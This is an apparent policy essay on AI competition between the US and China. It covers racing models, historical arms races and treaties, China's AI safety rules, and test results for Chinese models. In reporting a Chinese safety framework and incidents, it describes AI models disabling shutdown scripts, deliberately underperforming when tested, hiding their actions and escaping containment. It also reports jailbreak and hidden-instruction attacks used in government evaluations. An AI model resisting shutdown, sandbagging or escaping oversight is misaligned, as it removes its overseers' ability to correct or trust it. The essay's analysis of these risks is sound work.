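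The model covers the period from an AI that can automate the engineering side of AI research to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to get from the first to the second, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at that speed. These figures are therefore not forecasts, and the model can't show that real competition is this strong. It is more useful for comparing remedies. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partway, so the danger falls much less than it would if a rule slowed every lab. Requiring every lab to use a quarter of its compute for safety, without limiting speed,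 still leaves a 54% chance of catastrophe.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but contains no penalties and no limit on speed. In the model, the audits can make development safer, but each lab still gains just as much from going faster.

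AI labs would slow down if each published all its discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead and they would have no reason to hurry. In practice, labs release their work late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read it too.

### Safety that helps a company compete

Some precautions don't slow a company down, although every precaution does in Armstrong's formula, which subtracts safety from capability. Customers want an AI agent that follows instructions and doesn't lie to them, and a company that provides one may win business from a careless rival.

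Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which one company supplies a language model to competing product makers. Competition generally leads the product makers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may spend too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its safety work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should encourage companies to spend considerably on preventing many types of accident, but that frontier companies neglect research into possible catastrophes.

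Customers can tell when an agent is unreliable, but they can't easily see that it might escape control in rare circumstances, so they are unlikely to pay extra for protection against that. Competition may therefore improve everyday reliability while weakening the precautions that matter most for preventing loss of control.

Two-country models also usually treat each country as a single decision-maker and leave out its companies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges this limitation in its own model, which also leaves out smaller states and assumes that both sides learn about safety at the same fixed rate, whatever they spend on it.

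### What people and companies do under pressure

Experiments on this question are rare. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had 338 people play a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player could choose Safe development and move one step, or choose Unsafe development, move one and a half steps and earn a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or drawing. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

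The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a further exploratory analysis, the researchers found that the opponent's last move was the best predictor. After an opponent chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same rose by roughly 80% to 90%.

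Despite the paper's title, the evidence about falling behind is weaker, because the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The game also differs importantly from AI because the risk fell only on the player who took it. Still, people who become careless when their rival does are behaving as the stag hunt predicts.

Evidence from AI companies is more direct but harder to interpret. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave safety testers from months to days, which people familiar with the testing linked to pressure to release models quickly. That month OpenAI also revised its safety policy to say it might relax its requirements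 if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic similarly stopped promising to pause even if its competitors did not.

However, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that competitive pressure doesn't always lead a company to release a faulty model, at least when customers would notice the faults.

None of these cases shows that Chinese competition made an American company test less, because the pressure could have come from American rivals or investors. A better study would compare how long a company tested similar models when a rival was about to release one and when no rival was. That would require detailed internal testing records from the companies.

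## What earlier arms races show

Supporters of staying ahead assume that the rival really is racing, that hostile governments can't agree on limits, and that a lead lasts long enough to justify the danger of hurrying. Earlier arms races offer evidence on all three assumptions. There are too few cases for statistics, and both sides of the AI debate tend to cite the ones that suit them, so the reasons behind each outcome matter more than the number of cases favoring each side.

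### Was the rival really racing?

Scientists pressed for the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, because they feared Germany would build one. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) dates the peak of that fear to mid-1942. That June, the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had seen no intelligence about German work, but assumed that a rival with the same knowledge would make the same choice.

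The Germans had much the same knowledge but made the opposite choice. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), Hitler decided against a crash programme that same month, just as the Americans were moving from research to production. Hitler's armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war.

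Evidence of the mistake built up slowly. By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a spy at a German scientific publisher, had concluded that the German work was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, answered that failing to find a bomb programme didn't prove there was none. In November 1944 an American team captured documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was far behind even on reactors. *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* (Quinn, 2014) quotes the team's chief scientist as pointing out that the discovery came eight months before the first American test.

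The project continued anyway. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory when the German threat disappeared. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls why others stayed. Most often they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Groves had already told him in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

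The decision of 1942 was still reasonable. The Bulletin article calls the scientists "surely right" to press for the project on what they knew at the time, and a German monopoly would have been terrible enough to justify guarding against even a modest chance of it. But the race continued after the belief that started it was gone, because by then the people running it had other reasons to go on.

Fifteen years later the United States misjudged another rival. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Politicians soon warned of a "missile gap". Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, reprint a CIA history that compares an official estimate, approved in February 1960, with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have:

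| Date | Actual number of Soviet ICBM launchers | Joint estimate | US Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

In 1961 the United States had about forty ICBMs of its own, so the real gap was ten to one in its favour.

Several things pushed the estimates too high. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted in 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and Soviet secrecy made this hard to check. American analysts saw the Soviets repeatedly testing their first missile and expected them to deploy it widely, but the Soviets had decided to wait for a less cumbersome one. The Air Force, whose budget depended on the threat, gave the highest figures. The Army and Navy competed with it for money, and in the next estimate they predicted about 50 Soviet launchers for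 mid-1961, while the Air Force predicted about 200.

A CIA analyst calculated that a missile programme on the predicted scale would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody could find any sign of them. The Air Force replied that the search must be missing them. Satellites settled the argument. The first fully successful one, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. A year later the intelligence agencies cut their figure to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21*, although the Air Force still estimated about 50. The same document forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the true number fell within that range.

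Governments have also underestimated their rivals. American experts thought 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb, but it came almost four years sooner, as Houghton notes in a University of Maryland thesis. The evidence on missiles after 1961 is disputed. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* finds that similar false alarms recurred for decades, while the strategist Wohlstetter (1974) found that US defence secretaries regularly underestimated future Soviet forces. The Soviet Union did eventually build up its missile force. By mid-1964 American intelligence put it at more than 200 launchers, in another estimate that the U.S. State Department has since published.

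Before 1914, Germany really was racing Britain to build warships. Laws of 1898 and 1900 committed Germany to a battle fleet large enough to threaten Britain's. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which outclassed every older battleship, and Germany began building ships of the same type. Even so, the British overestimated their rival. In 1909 they ordered eight of the new ships in a single year because they feared that Germany was secretly building faster than it had announced. Germany had sped up much less than they feared, and some of the alarm had come from H. H. Mulliner, the head of an arms company that wanted orders.

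Some people reason about AI as Compton did, concluding that the Chinese government must be pursuing AGI because Chinese engineers know how to pursue it. There is still no good evidence that it is, though the Soviet bomb shows that a rival can also be closer than it looks. In 1961, better information corrected the American estimates and cost far less than the missiles.

### Limits between enemies

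In 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin for talks on slowing the naval race between Britain and Germany. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war in return for building ships more slowly. Britain refused because the promise would have left France exposed, and the talks failed. The race eased soon afterwards without an agreement, because Germany needed the money for its army.

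Ten years later the leading naval powers did reach an agreement. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 held the battleship fleets of Britain, the United States and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy, and stopped most new battleship construction for ten years. Britain couldn't afford to compete with American shipyards, and the US Congress didn't want to pay for more battleships. Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the other two promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific, which made Japan easier to defend. Battleships also took years to build and were hard to hide, which made violations easier to detect.

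The competition moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. Japanese naval officers resented the smaller fleet the treaty allowed their country, and the treaty's opponents gained influence after the army seized Manchuria in 1931. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed two years later.

The first plan to control nuclear weapons was far more ambitious. On 14 June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, beginning with the uranium mines, and inspect all countries. No government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

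The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with the American bombs destroyed first and inspections later. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. The American plan required the Soviets to open their territory and stop their bomb project while the United States still had its weapons, while the Soviet plan would have disarmed the Americans before they knew what Stalin was building. He already had a secret programme and may not have accepted any plan that ended it. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific within six weeks of Baruch's speech.

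*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes from this period that even radical schemes for international control can win broad support. The commission voted for the Baruch Plan, but the vote was useless without Soviet support. Negotiations continued until the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, according to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, an essay on the LessWrong forum.

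Later negotiators asked for less. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers ten months earlier, and fallout from their tests was contaminating milk at home. Talks had stalled for years over how many inspections were needed to tell underground tests from earthquakes. The treaty left out underground tests because each side could detect tests elsewhere without entering its rival's territory. The superpowers then carried out hundreds more tests underground. France and China refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb in 1964.

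President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two more agreements in Moscow in May 1972, less than three weeks after Nixon ordered the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country only two small sites for shooting down incoming missiles. The interim agreement known as SALT I froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

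Both governments could accept these limits because each already had enough missiles to retaliate after any attack, so a few more would have gained it little. A working missile defence might have upset that balance, and the other side would have built more missiles to overwhelm it. Each side could also count the other's launchers by satellite, without needing permission. But SALT I didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had begun deploying missiles with several warheads during the talks, and both countries went on to add thousands of warheads. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI limits, cites SALT as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate, but concedes that it didn't reduce arsenals.

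In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, 2,692 in total. People who favour negotiating from strength point out that the Soviet Union agreed only after NATO put new missiles in Europe in 1983. Others credit Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted to spend less on weapons and accepted inspections that his predecessors had refused. Both were probably necessary. Soviet negotiators walked out when the NATO missiles arrived, but without those missiles Gorbachev would have had much less to gain from a deal.

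Sceptics can fairly argue that rivals give up only what they can spare and then compete in whatever the treaty leaves out, as they did with cruisers, underground tests and extra warheads. The INF Treaty fits this argument less well, because both sides scrapped new and expensive missiles, and the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many as the United States.

The treatment of the weaker side explains these successes and failures better than hostility does, since the Cold War agreements were all between enemies. The Baruch Plan would have kept the Soviet Union from building a bomb, and the Washington treaty broke down when Japan would no longer accept a smaller navy than Britain's or America's. The 1963 ban on atmospheric tests didn't stop the Soviet Union, then well behind in missiles, from building more, and by 1972 it had roughly caught up.

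### How long a lead lasts

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted just over four years. Spies shortened it, above all Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. The American lead in hydrogen bombs was shorter, either nine months or three years depending on which Soviet test counts. The United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952. Nine months later the Soviet Union tested a weaker design that got part of its power from fusion, and in November 1955 a full two-stage hydrogen bomb.

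The American atomic monopoly may have hastened Japan's surrender, though historians still argue about this, and it may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, if Stalin ever considered one. It didn't stop him from imposing communist governments on Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin in 1948, and it didn't persuade him to accept the Baruch Plan. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and its leaders weren't willing to start a war to stop the Soviets from getting their own.

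A supporter of staying ahead could answer that the main benefit of the US lead was that Stalin never had four years alone with the bomb. That is a reasonable argument, though we can't know from history what he would have done with them. The history does show that a lead is temporary unless the leader uses it to stop the follower. People who expect superintelligence to be decisive think it could stop a rival without a war, and no earlier weapon tests that belief.

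American AI companies have a much shorter lead than the United States had with the atomic bomb. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, while the talks over the Baruch Plan alone lasted three years.

### Nuclear limits in 2026

Most of the Cold War limits no longer apply. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. New START, the last treaty that limited the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, capped each at 1,550 deployed warheads and expired in February 2026.

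Russian President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's central limits while the two sides worked out a successor. Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and his administration called for a new kind of arms control that would include China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

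China has consistently rejected three-way talks with the United States and Russia on cutting nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller, as Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) explains. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 for each of the other two. A freeze at those levels would leave China with about an eighth as many as either of them. China is instead building more warheads, and *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (Kroenig and Marine, 2026) cites a projection that it will have 1,500 by 2035. When the three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it.

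This gives some support to the argument for staying ahead. China is also behind in AI, so it may refuse any limit that would keep it behind. But it has been more willing to accept rules about conduct than limits on numbers. In 1996 it signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, though neither China nor the United States has ratified it. And China didn't cause the end of New START, which it had never joined.

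### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Governments ordered the battleships and missiles, and could stop by cancelling the orders. Private firms build frontier models largely with their own and investors' money, and sell them to millions of customers. An AI treaty would therefore be harder to carry out, because it would need national laws that bind companies. But Washington could slow its own companies without waiting for Beijing, at least for a time. The lesson about exaggerated threats applies to AI almost unchanged. Mulliner and the Air Force both stood to gain from the alarms they raised, and so did Sam Altman when he claimed that there was a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project".

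Missiles also have no civilian use, so a government can give them up without hurting its economy. Broad limits on AI could slow a country's economic growth and medical research. The closest precedent is the failed Baruch Plan, because uranium could fuel power stations as well as bombs. A narrow limit looks more achievable, as it did in 1963. It might, for example, restrict automated AI research above an agreed threshold but not the use of AI in factories and hospitals.

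AI models are far easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Fuchs gave the Soviets a bomb design, but they still had to find uranium and build reactors. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it on any suitable chips, and distillation can reproduce some of its abilities without a theft. An AI lead is therefore likely to be even shorter than a nuclear one, except where it depends on the chips. Agreements to destroy finished weapons are also hard to apply to AI. The superpowers could destroy every missile covered by the INF Treaty, but nobody can recall all the copies of an open-weight model.

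A rival's progress in AI may also be harder to judge. The Bulletin article warns that software is more difficult to verify than traditional military technology, and cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who thinks advances in AI are relatively easy to fake. Khrushchev's bluff about his missiles lasted until satellite photographs exposed it. Satellites can also photograph data centres, but the pictures can't show how capable the AI models inside are.

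Technology can also change faster than negotiators can agree on limits. The SALT negotiations took two and a half years, and missiles with several warheads went into service before the talks ended. AI models can change far more in that time, so an agreement that names particular capabilities could be out of date before anyone signs it.

The biggest difference is that AI may endanger its own maker. A nuclear weapon can go off by accident, but it doesn't pursue goals of its own. In 1942, even a small chance of a German bomb could justify an American bomb project, because the project added little danger to the United States itself. If a hurried AI project might escape its makers' control and cause the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent, a government needs much better evidence that its rival is racing before it races too.

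Fallout is the nearest nuclear equivalent to loss of control of AI, because atmospheric tests harmed the testing country's own citizens. That gave Washington and Moscow a reason to stop the tests even though they barely trusted each other. But by 1963 scientists had measured radioactive strontium in children's teeth, while political and business leaders still disagree about whether loss of control is a serious danger. It can give Washington and Beijing a reason to cooperate only if both come to believe the danger is real.

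## AI safety rules and practice inside China

Beijing's actions at home are a good test of whether it believes in these dangers, because no treaty or foreign government requires anything of it there. China has more binding national rules on AI than the United States, but most of them govern the content AI may provide to the Chinese public. For catastrophic misuse and loss of control, it has official advice, company promises and, since the summer of 2026, a couple of cases in which Chinese developers withheld something.

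### What the law requires

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. Anyone who offers such a service to the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites people to subvert the state. The measures also cover discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. A service that could sway public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register with the CAC, which had registered 346 services by March 2025.

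A 2024 technical standard requires companies to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including separatism, ethnic hatred, gender discrimination and leaked trade secrets. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. None of the 31 risks is specific to biological weapons or hacking.

The 2023 measures exempt research on systems that a company doesn't offer to the public. A Chinese company could therefore run internal tests without registering anything, including the kind of test during which OpenAI's agents escaped.

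Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video must carry labels, some visible to users and some hidden in the file's data. These rules help against fraud and fake news but don't address models that can hack a power company. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added its first mention of AI and commit the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. In *AI Safety in China #23*, the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI interprets the amendments as a policy signal that places no new duties on developers.

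The regulator has been more willing to impose binding rules on companies when the concern is harm to children. In 2026 it issued rules on AI companions after loosening them for the industry but tightening them for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

A rule aimed at dangerous capabilities did not appear until October 2026, and it was only a draft. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. Because these are export controls, they would not limit what a Chinese company may build or test at home. Concordia AI also reads the draft as not ending the release of open-weight models.

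### Advice and promises

Official thinking about extreme risks appears mostly in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a standards committee under the CAC's guidance, has issued a new version every September since 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the framework isn't binding but may preview later standards and regulations.

The first version of TC260's AI safety framework mentioned AI seizing control from humans as something that might happen one day. The second, in 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The third, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September and describes incidents that have already been in the news. Some models disabled the script meant to shut them down. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. The framework also mentions models that broke out of isolation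 and into real outside systems to improve their test scores. This closely matches the Hugging Face incident, although the framework names no company.

It also warns that AI is starting to improve itself, and that people may be unable to predict or control the speed and direction of progress. Rogue agents and self-improving AI were also Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down. TC260 draws a milder conclusion. It calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for research into common rules on catastrophic risks, but makes promoting innovation the "first priority". It also lists foreign export controls among the safety risks of AI, because they could cut off supplies of chips and software.

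The framework came out about a week before Xi's visit to Washington, but it was probably not written for the visit, since earlier versions also appeared in September. Xi's first known mention of loss of control of AI was in July. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* cautions that neither the speech nor other policy signals make clear whether China's leaders worry about alignment in the way safety researchers do.

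Chinese officials can react quickly to a particular product. In March 2026 the national cybersecurity response team warned users about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that attackers could trick into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a guide jokingly titled the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", after the agent's mascot. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the title drew over a million views on one social network. TC260 has since proposed eight standards for agents, six of them for the next year or two. The proposals mostly address data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one agent to another, but they also include limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

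In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for serious dangers and be open about what the models can do. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes the researcher Scott Singer, who saw "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in the two countries. But the Chinese commitments don't specify when a company must halt development. The early policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows, although Anthropic has since weakened its own.

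In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published a framework covering seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. For each danger, a yellow line gives early warning and a red line marks an intolerable risk. A developer whose model crosses a red line should suspend development or deployment, but the framework does not bind the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot. When the laboratory tested recent frontier models that month, it found none over a red line. It placed most of them past the yellow line for manipulation and could not rule out the same for biological and chemical risks.

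China also has a national safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in 2025. It brings together leading experts, but Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) conclude in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that it faces obstacles in turning these experts' ambitions into influence.

### What testers found

The most detailed public tests of Chinese models come from the US government's CAISI. Its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models tested whether agents would obey malicious instructions hidden in material they read while doing a task for a user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to obey them than the American frontier agents were. Testers also made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get round a model's safeguards. The DeepSeek model complied with 94% of these requests,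 compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI's later test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking shows that political control is separate from this kind of safety. CAISI found the model heavily censored in Chinese, about as much as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. It scored 50.5 on CVE-Bench, a hacking test, below OpenAI's GPT-5 (65.6) but above DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's open-weight model (42.2).

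In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, before the company published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two exercises. In the first, each model had to turn known flaws into working attacks, using 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The top result was the ability to run any program on the victim's machine. The second was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

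| | Kimi K3 | Best American models | GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited to run any program | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average | not given |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | up to 7 in 10 | not given |

Kimi K3 was therefore much less dangerous than the best American models, though it could sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network by itself if somebody gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real attack would be harder. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare only what the models can do.

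Chinese testers have found similar weaknesses. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, tested 15 models from three companies and found high risks, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The academy kept most of the results anonymous, so customers couldn't use them to choose a safer model. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

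Concordia AI also tracks American and Chinese models on a risk index, which combines how capable a model is in a dangerous field with how well its safeguards work. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that the highest score rose over a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Scores for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families stayed low in every field. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax had high peak scores at first but later improved in some fields, including cyberattacks.

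By May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* was reporting that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stalled. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold. Concordia had launched a new version of its risk monitor in July, so changes in the tests may account for some of the increase.

Chinese companies themselves publish less about safety. The *International AI Safety Report* counted at least 12 companies with published frontier safety frameworks by late 2025, none of them a leading Chinese developer. Zhipu promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one by February 2025, but missed the deadline. DeepSeek did include safety results in its paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after the model's release. The company rated the model's built-in safety as moderate and comparable to that of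 OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### Two models held back

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights, citing cybersecurity risk, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. It was the first leading Chinese developer to hold back weights for that reason. Zhipu also advertised the skill that raised the concern, saying its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and presented the new model as a help to defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) observes that Chinese labs were training their open models to be better at cyber tasks while some American labs were slowing releases.

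Moonshot went further in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed data about cyberattacks from the model's initial training text and later training exercises, but kept general programming data. Baptista reports that the finished model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The preceding model had scored only 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

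The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since the last model, so the model Moonshot released was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world on Artificial Analysis's old test, so the precaution doesn't seem to have hurt the company much.

Removing knowledge from an open-weight model makes sense because users can strip out a trained refusal fairly easily, while restoring missing skills takes data, compute and expertise. That effort might deter a criminal, but a state's hackers could still restore the skills.

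Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit is relative to other developers' models, so if American companies keep raising the frontier, Moonshot can release increasingly dangerous models and still meet its aim.

The motive isn't clear. China's draft export controls appeared only a week before the announcement, too late to explain changes in training, though Moonshot may have known the controls were coming. Moonshot had also been embarrassed over the summer by the British and American test results and by Kimi K3's behavior. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that the model was one of several that acted outside the limits of their safety tests. Whatever the reason, a leading Chinese developer gave up some capability for safety while competing hard for customers.

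### The American comparison

The United States also has a gap between law and practice. Federal review of new models is voluntary, at least in name, but California's SB 53, a binding law, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A watchdog group soon accused OpenAI of breaking the law, which the company denied.

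| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| National law on AI output | Mandatory assessment, registration and labels | No equivalent |
| Binding rules on catastrophic risk | Draft export controls | None nationally; SB 53 in California |
| Government review before release | Mandatory for many public services, mainly about content | Nominally voluntary, with a focus on security |
| Published company safety frameworks, late 2025 | None from the leading developers | Most leading developers |
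| Models held back or weakened in 2026 | GLM-5.3 weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6.1 Astra, Fable 5, Mythos 5 |

China's AI laws focus on speech, while California's focus on catastrophic risks. Company practices differ more in degree than in kind. American developers publish more, and their models resist misuse better, but they also build the most dangerous models. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three outside organisations in July, the month of the Hugging Face incident.

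The two governments have also behaved differently. In June 2026 Washington cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while Zhipu released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) says GLM-5.2 matched the agentic abilities of Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model less capable than those two. Beijing therefore had less reason to worry about GLM-5.2's release.

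### Do the rules give way to growth?

Sceptics think China's rules protect the Communist Party first and the public second. China Media Project argues that parts of the Chinese state's approach are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies", and that the Party's plans to use AI to strengthen the country limit what individual companies and scientists can do. HRIC (2026), a human rights group, cites research showing that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. If a government says it tests every chatbot for safety, it may therefore mean that it checks whether the chatbot refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen massacre.

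They can also point to rules that weakened when growth was at stake. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI measures required output to be true and accurate. The final version, three months later, only required companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and it added the exemption for research. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes how the CAC then avoided rushing out new binding laws and relied on TC260's frameworks to keep its influence. The think tank that tested the coding models ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

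Open-weight models are the hardest for Beijing to regulate because they bring China influence abroad. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials didn't consider the risk unacceptable. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes signs that Beijing may treat some models more strictly in future.

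Much of this criticism also applies to Washington, because Trump has resisted regulation. If putting growth first proves that a government isn't serious about safety, neither the US nor the Chinese government is serious about it.

The Party's insistence on control could also help safety, because a party that won't tolerate an unapproved chatbot has little reason to welcome an AI that nobody can switch off. The registration system already lets officials examine models before public release, and they could add tests for hacking or biological weapons. They would still have to extend the rules to internal research, where an AI's escape is most likely to begin.

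Chinese developers began holding things back as their models approached dangerous levels of hacking ability, at roughly the same point as American developers. This could mean that their earlier carelessness partly reflected weaker models, and that their caution will grow as they catch up. Sceptics can reply that the companies gave up little in both Chinese cases and announced them themselves. Beijing has not publicly blocked a leading company's frontier model as too dangerous to release.

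## How China and its rivals have kept past agreements

People who say China would not keep limits on AI usually point to promises it has broken. Chinese analysts respond by citing agreements the United States has left. Many of the claims on both sides are accurate, but breaking a promise is different from withdrawing from an agreement.

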